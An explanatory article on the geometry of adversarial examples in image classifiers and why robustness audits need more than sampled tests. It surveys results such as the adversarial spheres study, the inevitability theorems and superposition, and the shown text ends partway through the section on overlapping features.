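# Why high-dimensional image classifiers are hard to audit for adversarial vulnerabilities

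## Images as points in a very large space, and what an audit must show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Nearly all leading classifiers since the early 2010s have been deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs instead of following rules written by a programmer. They classify ordinary photographs well, but they fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered with small changes, often too small for a person to see. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. An audit is an attempt, often by an outsider, to find out whether a classifier has such weaknesses before people rely on it. But a classifier accepts vastly more images than anyone could try, so most of what an auditor would like to know concerns images that nobody has ever fed to the model.

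### From picture to point

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Programs commonly divide by 255, so that intensities run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. All these numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per number. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and a 224×224 one, a common size for photographs, has 150,528. The number of coordinates is the dimension of the input, n, and the set of all images the classifier can receive is its input space.

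A classifier is then a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point in the space. The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Most networks also convert the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. The decision boundary is the set of points where two labels tie for the highest score, so even a tiny step across it changes the label.

Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit an image's correct label. The gradient of the loss at an image is a list of n numbers, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Anyone who has the gradient knows which way to nudge each of the 150,528 coordinates to make the model do worse. This information is local, so it becomes less reliable as the image moves away from the starting point.

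### How far, and how many

Calling a change small requires a measure of its size, called a norm, and two norms are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but an ℓ2 norm of only about 1.7. Shifting every coordinate of a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.016 but an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Neither norm matches human sight very closely. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left is a large change in both norms, but nobody would notice it.

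A perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that an attacker may make to an image. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an attacker who starts from the image x may submit any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and all coordinates between 0 and 1.

Each coordinate takes 256 values, so there are 256^n possible images with n coordinates. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, each coordinate can stay the same or change by up to four steps in either direction. This gives nine possible values per coordinate and 9^n variants of one image.

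| Image | Coordinates (n) | Possible images | Variants of one image within ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | about 10^7,398 | about 10^2,931 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | about 10^362,507 | about 10^143,640 |

The last column ignores clipping. It counts nine values for every coordinate, but a coordinate near 0 or 255 has fewer. This hardly matters, because even an all-black 224×224 image, whose coordinates can only increase, has about 10^105,214 variants.

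A test set of 50,000 images is large by the standards of the field. If an auditor used all 50,000 tests on one photograph, they would cover about one in 10^143,635 of its variants. A machine that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

Every one of the 10^143,640 variants in the last column of the table looks more or less like the original photograph, and an attacker who can submit a file can submit any of them. This is true even if nearly all of the 10^362,507 possible images look like television static and no camera will ever produce them. It is also true if natural images occupy a region of much lower dimension than the pixel count implies, as Higham (2023) suggests they may in *Can We Rely on AI?*.

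### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a nearly identical one. Until then, it was natural to assume that the network would label both correctly. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. Computing the exact minimum is hard in general, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, they made AlexNet, a celebrated network of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

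A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented the best-known picture in the field. The original is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss at that photograph, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every coordinate by 0.007 in the direction that raises the loss. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, that is about one step out of 255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labels the new image "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

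The ℓ∞ budget here is about the smallest change that the file format can express. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a camera or a file discards anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to treat the two pictures differently. Theorists are still working out why such errors lie so close to ordinary images; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example of this work.

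Auditors can no longer assume that a classifier that labels a tested image correctly will also label nearby images correctly, which is a serious problem for an audit.

### What auditability is

A model is auditable if an auditor with a given level of access and effort can establish how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. This depends on the auditor, so the same network may be auditable for someone who has its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a month of computing time, but not for someone who can only send it a thousand pictures.

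To draw conclusions about inputs they didn't test, an auditor needs something that connects those inputs to the ones they did. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies fairness audits of an online platform that may swap its model after the audit, provided the new model agrees with the old one on every input the auditor tried. It proves that if the platform's type of model is flexible enough to fit any labelling of the inputs, the answer to one query carries no information about the answer to any other, and no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random. The setting is narrow, because an honest developer doesn't swap models and a trained network is one particular function, not an arbitrary one. Still, the theorem shows that an auditor of a very flexible model who has only a list of queries and answers lacks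 a link between those answers and the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Auditability is easy to confuse with accuracy, robustness and explainability. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives workable definitions of these three properties. Accuracy is how correct a model's outputs are for its task, on a stated measure. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change. Explainability is how well people can understand the outputs or behaviour.

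Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28×28 = 784 grey pixels. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to a constant; the sign of the total, w·x + b, decides the label. Its error rate was 1.6%. A change δ to the image alters the total by w·δ, so a change within an ℓ∞ budget ε, which lets each pixel move by up to ε, can alter it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. If the total is further from zero than ε‖w‖₁, no change within the budget can flip the label. If it is nearer, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction pushes the total towards zero will flip the label, ignoring any clipping of pixels to their valid range. With ε = 0.25, a budget that leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

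This model was accurate but had almost no robustness. It was still about as easy to audit as a classifier can be, because one line of algebra covers roughly 10^1,649 variants of each image. Explainability had little to do with how auditable it was. Anyone can print the 784 weights as a picture and read the most damaging change directly from them, but Goodfellow and colleagues remark that this change doesn't look to a human as if it is related to 3s and 7s.

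The example also shows that an enormous input space does not by itself make a classifier hard to audit. The size rules out trying every image, but it is still possible to reason about all of them together. For a deep network, this is difficult because no known formula is both exact and nearly as quick to compute as the one in the example. A network that is hard to audit is not necessarily vulnerable, since it might withstand every change within the budget even though no one can show it.

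### Three claims an audit might make

Owotogbe and colleagues describe a robustness audit as a judgement on whether the evidence supports a stated claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. An auditor therefore has to state the claim before assessing the evidence. An audit for adversarial vulnerability could address three possible claims, which need very different evidence.

**A failure exists.** For some image x, a change δ within the budget makes the model give x + δ a wrong label. The altered image is itself the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the model on it once, whether it was found using a gradient or by a lucky guess. If a search finds no such image, how strongly that suggests none exists depends on how good the search was.

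The claim that **failures are rare** is about a rate, which depends on the distribution, D, from which the inputs come. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the general form as the probability that a record drawn from D satisfies a fixed yes-or-no rule, such as "the prediction is wrong". Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that keeps a specified accuracy when test pictures carry random noise of a stated severity. The evidence for such a claim is a random sample from D, and the precision of the estimated rate depends on the size of that sample, not the size of the input space. With 50,000 independent draws, the estimate will usually be within half a percentage point of the truth. But the estimate applies only to D, and an attacker does not draw inputs from D.

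**No failure exists within the budget.** This means that for a given image x that the classifier f labels correctly, f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. One exception refutes the claim. To support it, an auditor must either check every variant, which the table above shows is infeasible, or give a mathematical argument that covers them all.

A classifier that rarely fails under random noise can still fail on every image when the changes are chosen deliberately. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images of a small digit-reading network, and its error rate was 0%, to the nearest percent. When they chose the changes deliberately, an average distortion of 0.058, little more than half as much, was enough to make it misread every image. An auditor who had tested with noise could truthfully have reported that failures at that distance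 were rare, but would have been wrong to conclude that there were none.

### What access buys

Auditors seldom get to choose what they may look at. With black-box access, they can only submit images and see the outputs. With white-box access, they also have the weights and can compute gradients from them. Definitions of these terms vary a little. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, counts knowledge of the training data as part of a white-box attack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts training data, documentation and similar material in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and uses "grey-box" for partial access to the model's inner workings.

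Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One of their reasons is that, with so many possible inputs, a black-box auditor must rely on hunches about which ones to try, and so misses the failures that typical test sets also miss. These failures include adversarial examples and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, for instance by tampering with its training data, and that stays dormant on ordinary inputs. The pattern that activates it is called the trigger. In Vassilev and colleagues' example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels that makes the model output the label the attacker wants.

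They add that gradients give attackers a direction to follow instead of a hunch, which is why white-box attacks dominate in vision. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, whereas someone who understood the model's internal computation might find evidence that a failure does not exist.

Access to a model's weights makes gradients much easier to compute, but Higham notes that a black-box attacker can estimate them by changing inputs slightly and watching the output. The naive method takes 150,529 queries to estimate a single gradient for a 224×224 image, one for the original and one per coordinate, and it requires the model to return scores as well as labels. With the weights, it takes one backward pass through the network. An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different network and hope that it fools the target too,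 which takes few queries or none. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a set of digits and scaled up the adversarial examples made for the first to a distortion of 0.1. The second misclassified 43% of them, against 2.7% of images with random noise of the same strength. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection against attackers, which is a good reason to let auditors see them even when the public can't.

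The point about guarantees is correct, but it implies only that white-box access lets auditors look for a guarantee, not that it provides one. Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis of large networks is an unsolved problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. It also argues that such access has real merits, because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in use and the method works whatever is inside the system. Black-box access can be necessary and still be insufficient, and the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

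The access an auditor needs seems to depend on the claim being tested. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained simulated auditors with varying amounts of access, queries and computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap, a difference between two averages. Access was decisive for catching a developer who had substituted the response to a different input. In some cases, one resource could replace another. The classifiers in the fairness task had five input coordinates, so the measured trade-offs won't transfer to photographs, but the pattern fits the three claims. An auditor can estimate how often a model errs on a stated distribution with queries alone. An auditor looking for a failure can make up for missing gradients by using more queries. But no feasible number of queries can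 show that no failure exists within the perturbation budget. For that, the auditor needs the weights or some guaranteed fact about how the model was built.

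## Why errors can be rare and yet close to almost every image

The small digit-reading network that Szegedy and colleagues tested misread almost none of the noisy images but every one of the deliberately altered ones. These results reflect different properties of the network's error set, which is all the inputs it labels wrongly. The error rate under noise measures the set's volume near an image, as the chance that a random point there falls in the set. Vulnerability to attack depends on the distance from the image to the nearest point in the set. On a map, a region that covers 1% of the area can be far from most of the rest. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a region with the same share of the volume is often close to almost every point.

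### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, about 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, a bound in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows that at most one point in 3.7 million lies further from the equator than that. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each of the 3,072 coordinates is typically around 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, and 0.1 is more than five times its typical size.

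If a high-dimensional sphere is divided in half, at the equator or in any other way, nearly every point in one half is close to the other half. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Isoperimetric inequalities, a related family of results, identify which sets of a given size have the fewest points close to them. Among sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest. Since almost every point is close to even a hemisphere, almost every point is also close to any other set of that size.

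### The half-space relation

A classifier's error set is usually much smaller than half of the space. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple case in which volume determines distance exactly. Suppose the decision boundary near a correctly labelled image x is flat, so that the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from x to the plane, and let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight towards it. A change δ causes an error when it moves the image at least d in the direction u, that is, when u·δ ≥ d.

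Now let δ be Gaussian noise, which adds to each coordinate an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The quantity u·δ is a weighted sum of these numbers, and because the squares of the weights in u add up to 1, it follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (σ = 1) falls below t. The error rate in noise, μ, is then Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

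d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This result does not depend on the dimension n, but the length of the noise does. The squared length of δ is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√n and hardly varies from one draw to the next.

In Ford and colleagues' example, a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise of scale σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the original image, whatever the dimension. The typical length of the noise, however, grows with dimension, from about 0.17 in three dimensions to about 5.54 for a 32×32 colour image. The nearest error to that colour image is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

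| Dimension (n) | Typical length of the noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to nearest error (1% error rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 784 (28×28, grey) | 2.8 | 0.23 | 12 |
| 3,072 (32×32, colour) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224×224, colour) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the label, while an attacker makes the whole change along u. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, moves each one by about one step out of 255. The noise in the example moves a typical coordinate by about 25 steps.

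As errors become rarer, their distance from the image grows slowly. If the error rate in this noise fell ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance would only roughly double, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Rates that low are also hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images with σ = 0.15, the network labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy images it had not seen.

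### How well real networks fit

The half-space relation assumes a flat boundary, which deep networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from it. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the error rate reached 1%. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. This attack changes the image in repeated steps guided by the gradient and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. Most images lay close to the line that the relation predicts. The largest departures came from a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images as training proceeds. Its nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

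An attack can miss the nearest error, so these distances are upper limits. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had scale 0.08. The relation puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. I would therefore trust the relation for the rough scale of the distances, but not for a particular image.

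Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is μ, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The best case is when the errors fill a half-space. The bound requires no assumption about photographs, because all the randomness comes from the noise. But it covers only the noisy copies, and the clean image at their centre could be farther from an error. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.7 of a 32×32 image and wrong everywhere beyond. In noise of scale 0.1, its error rate would be about 1% and most noisy copies would be very close to an error, yet the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest one.

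Nobody expects a trained network's error set to have exactly that shape, but Ford and colleagues found one exception. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, resisted small, deliberately chosen changes better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is not close to flat.

### Large noise, small attacks

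Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random changes to the same images. When an attack found a small change that fooled the network, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its length. On CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. In the median case, the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Random changes of up to twice the length caused at least one error in 2,000 tries on only 0.17% of those vulnerable images, rising to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, the attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, and random changes of up to ten times the length caused errors on just 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable ones.

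Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and testers apply random changes drawn from a ball of radius δ. The chance that one such change causes an error is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the dimension. This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, so testers would need an enormous number of samples to find even one error.

Real networks failed under noise more often than a flat boundary would predict. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, noise must be about 17 times as long as the smallest chosen change that causes an error before one noisy copy in 2,000 is misclassified. On these networks, noise ten times as long was enough to reach that rate for two images in five. Part of the difference may be that the attack had not found the nearest error. The two studies still agree on the main point. They look contradictory only because Ford and colleagues used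 noise strong enough to produce a 1% error rate, which for a flat boundary means noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the margin, the gap between typical images and the boundary. They constructed a case in which this gap shrinks towards zero as the dimension rises, and the chance that random noise causes an error stays fixed. If the gap stays the same size instead, even a small one is enough to make such errors rare. Developers want a margin because a classifier without one would fail constantly, but the margin also makes random tests likely to miss the classifier's vulnerability.

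Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack, but Sutton and colleagues found little improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy.

### Two spheres

Nobody can write down the data distribution or the correct class boundary for photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*) therefore uses an invented task in which both are known. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A simple rule classifies every point correctly by comparing its distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15.

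They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changes and the altered point is as legitimate an input as the original. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

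The accompanying theorem applies to every classifier for this task, whether or not it is a neural network. Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, is the furthest from a random point on average. In high dimensions, even a small cap reaches nearly to the equator, and almost all the points are near the equator. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. At n = 500, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in ten million.

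The researchers then compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, from a small network to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Nearly all of their measurements were close to the limit. So these networks were about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate could be, and making them much more robust would require making errors far rarer.

One of the three designs can be checked exactly because its boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. The classifier is perfect if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. It learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, and the researchers estimated its true error rate at no more than about one in 10^11. Yet well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range.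 The mistakes in different directions cancel on a typical point, but the classifier gets a point wrong if it lies along a direction whose coefficient is out of range. An auditor who sampled inputs would almost certainly have passed this classifier, while one who could read the 500 coefficients would have seen that it was flawed.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the argument on real data and found that it does not extend to MNIST, where the digits vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. They placed a half-space at the far end of the direction of greatest variation. This gave them a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier could therefore be about as accurate as that network on clean digits and have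 errors five times further away, so no theorem based on accuracy alone could explain the network's vulnerability.

### The inevitability theorems and their premises

Shafahi and colleagues moved from spheres to the cube of all images with intensities between 0 and 1. Their argument has two steps. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, the volume that is both inside the class's region and further than ε from its edge is at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), with ε in the ℓ2 norm. Images of the class are safe from attack only if they lie in this small volume. How many of them can fit there depends on how tightly they crowd together, which the researchers measure by U, the highest value of the class's probability density. The probability that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example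 within ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If images of the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a budget of ε = 1 would be enough for 99.97% of them. The cube for 32×32 colour images measures 55 between opposite corners, so a change of 1 is small.

The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose that the images of a class were still completely random but used only half of the intensity range in each coordinate. U would then be 2^3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a typical change of a third of the full range in every coordinate. Such a change would ruin any picture. Photographs are much more concentrated than this imaginary class, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorem still holds for them, but it may guarantee adversarial examples only at large distances.

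The result is weaker still for the ℓ∞ norm, which many image attacks use. On the cube, the bound is the same for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ budget above 1 is meaningless, and the formula above gives no useful bound at a budget of 4/255.

Shafahi and colleagues list several reasons, including crowding, why attacks might fail despite their theorems. A classifier could decline to label most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into the "don't know" region. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute. The researchers conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

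### Whether dimension itself is to blame

Images can gain pixels without classifiers becoming easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues show this by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 4, the dimension rises from 784 to 12,544, but the pictures are the same. A classifier for the large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shrinks the ℓ2 length of any change by at least a factor of b, so if the small-digit classifier withstands changes of length ε, the large-digit one withstands changes of length bε. The images are also b times as long in this norm, so the best achievable robustness relative to image length is unchanged.

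In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool as the digit images grew. Adversarially trained networks behaved as their theorem predicts, withstanding changes about twice as long each time the image width doubled. The researchers also compared 56×56 digit images with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have the same number of classes and almost the same number of dimensions (3,072, against 3,136 for the digits). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. That fits their theorem, but the comparison doesn't show whether the data themselves limit robustness or the networks failed to train well on harder data.

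Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point to a different quantity, the codimension. Suppose real images occupy a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension k within the n-dimensional input space. The codimension is then n − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. Training images all lie on the surface, so they carry no direct information about the correct label just off it. A classifier can therefore be right about every real image and still be wrong about points a tiny distance away. The errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, by contrast, were on the data surface itself.

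Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two concentric circles, each a class, in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles stayed the same and the training points covered them densely, yet networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. At codimension 500, 93% of the adversarial changes pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, correctly classified essentially all of the same altered points. That alone is weak evidence, because the attack was aimed at the networks, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust when the training points cover the surface densely enough. On MNIST, where such coverage can't be assumed, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it.

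High codimension therefore gives a classifier many directions in which to err, but does not force it to. In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) give an intuitive argument that trained models do err because the data do not constrain the classifier off the surface, so its behaviour there is essentially random. For a linear model whose data lie in a flat subspace, whether this happens depends on the initial weights, because plain gradient training never alters the weights in directions perpendicular to that subspace. If the weights in those directions start at zero, they stay at zero, and changing the input in those directions does not affect the output.

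Deep networks start training with random weights. To keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, developers give each weight a typical size of one over the square root of its unit's number of inputs, which is 1/√n for a unit connected to all n pixels. As with the model that told 3s from 7s, an ℓ∞ attacker can change this unit's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. Random noise of the same size per pixel would mostly cancel out and change the output by only about ε. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved that the √n growth holds for a broad class of deep networks at the start of training, almost regardless of their design. From 32×32 to 224×224 colour images, √n grows sevenfold.

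The proof assumes random, independent weights, but trained weights are neither, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, much as Shafahi and colleagues had enlarged the digits. Accuracy did not change with size, but the gradients still grew in proportion to √n, so vulnerability rose. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size but lowered accuracy somewhat. On photographs whose extra pixels held real detail, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better at full size than on shrunken copies.

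The enlargement experiments are good evidence that dimension alone does not explain adversarial vulnerability. Extra pixels do not lower the robustness a classifier could have, but networks built and trained in the standard way fall short of it, and the gap widens as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradients, while other researchers propose superposition, the overlapping of features inside the network, as the explanation.

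### What follows for real photographs

One objection to the sphere and cube theorems is that photographs are not spread evenly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that image data do not fill the cube and become more concentrated as resolution rises, so higher resolution ought to help a classifier. Shafahi and colleagues have a partial reply for images that lie on a surface with no volume. Adding a little random noise to every pixel makes the images fill some volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy versions. But their density can still be so high that the guarantee is uninformative. With noise of up to 4/255 per coordinate on 32×32 colour images, the guarantee in the worst case this method allows begins only at a distance of about 41, in a cube whose diagonal is about 55.

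Human vision raises a second difficulty. The isoperimetric theorems hold for any classifier, including a person naming pictures. If the theorems implied that most photographs have errors close to them, this should be true for people too. But people still see a panda in the altered panda photograph, and they appear to be far less affected by such changes in general.

People's errors may be further from most images than a network's because people make fewer errors. Ford and colleagues note that networks are distinctly worse than people at recognising noisy images, and a lower error rate allows the nearest error to be further away. I doubt that this is enough. If errors fill a half-space, the distance to them grows only in proportion to the noise a classifier can tolerate. To have errors ten times further away than the network in Ford and colleagues' example, a person would need to stay 99%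 accurate with noise of scale σ = 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. So either human errors are arranged very differently from a half-space in pixel space, or people have nearby errors that nobody has found. It is hard to exclude undiscovered errors because no one can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to search for them.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Zhao judges that they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. Real images may lie near a structured surface, and no standard norm matches human perception. Zhao also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would in principle identify it, but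 no efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data can find it. If classifying photographs is such a problem, networks could remain vulnerable even though geometry permits a robust classifier.

Ford and colleagues' bound for noisy images is the result an auditor can most safely apply elsewhere, because it holds for any photograph and any classifier. If 1% of the noisy copies of a picture produce errors, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 2.33σ of an error. For most of the networks they tested, the clean picture was about that close too. But finding no errors on random inputs is no evidence that the nearest error is far away. Gilmer and colleagues' network passed 20 million such tests even though there were errors 0.18 away.

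## Whether overlapping features inside the network cause the vulnerability

An auditor could find the flaw in Gilmer and colleagues' ellipsoid classifier by reading its coefficients. A similar method for deep networks would let an auditor predict where attacks will succeed without searching through images. One proposal starts from the possibility that a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so that they overlap and changing one disturbs others. If this overlap causes adversarial vulnerability, an auditor could measure the overlap instead of searching for attacks.

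A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its activations, which form a point in a space just as pixel values do. One view is that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the activations are roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one image and overlapping ones seldom appear together, but an attacker can make them do so.

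### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network must identify the strongest of three features in an input, but its hidden layer has only two dimensions. It represents the features with the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, 0.71). For feature strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the hidden layer holds h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with h. The directions v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, but v₃ has a dot product of 0.71 with each of them. Features 1 and 2 therefore add to the score of feature 3 even when feature 3 is absent, an effect called interference.

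An input with strengths (0.6, 0, 0.4) gets scores of 0.88, 0.28 and 0.82, so the network correctly picks feature 1. Raising the strength of feature 2 from 0 to 0.1 leaves the score of feature 1 at 0.88 but increases that of feature 3 to 0.89. The network then picks feature 3, although feature 3 is no stronger than before and feature 1 is still the strongest.

An attacker who adjusts all three feature strengths can alter the answer with a change of ℓ2 length 0.07, most of it in feature 2. If the three directions were perpendicular, the smallest change that altered the answer would have length 0.14, and it would work only by making feature 3 as strong as feature 1.

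In a large network, many small overlaps can add up. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and an attacker raises each by 0.02, the target feature's score rises by 0.2. A network can learn a threshold that suppresses the usual amount of interference, but an attacker can coordinate the changes so that their sum exceeds the threshold.

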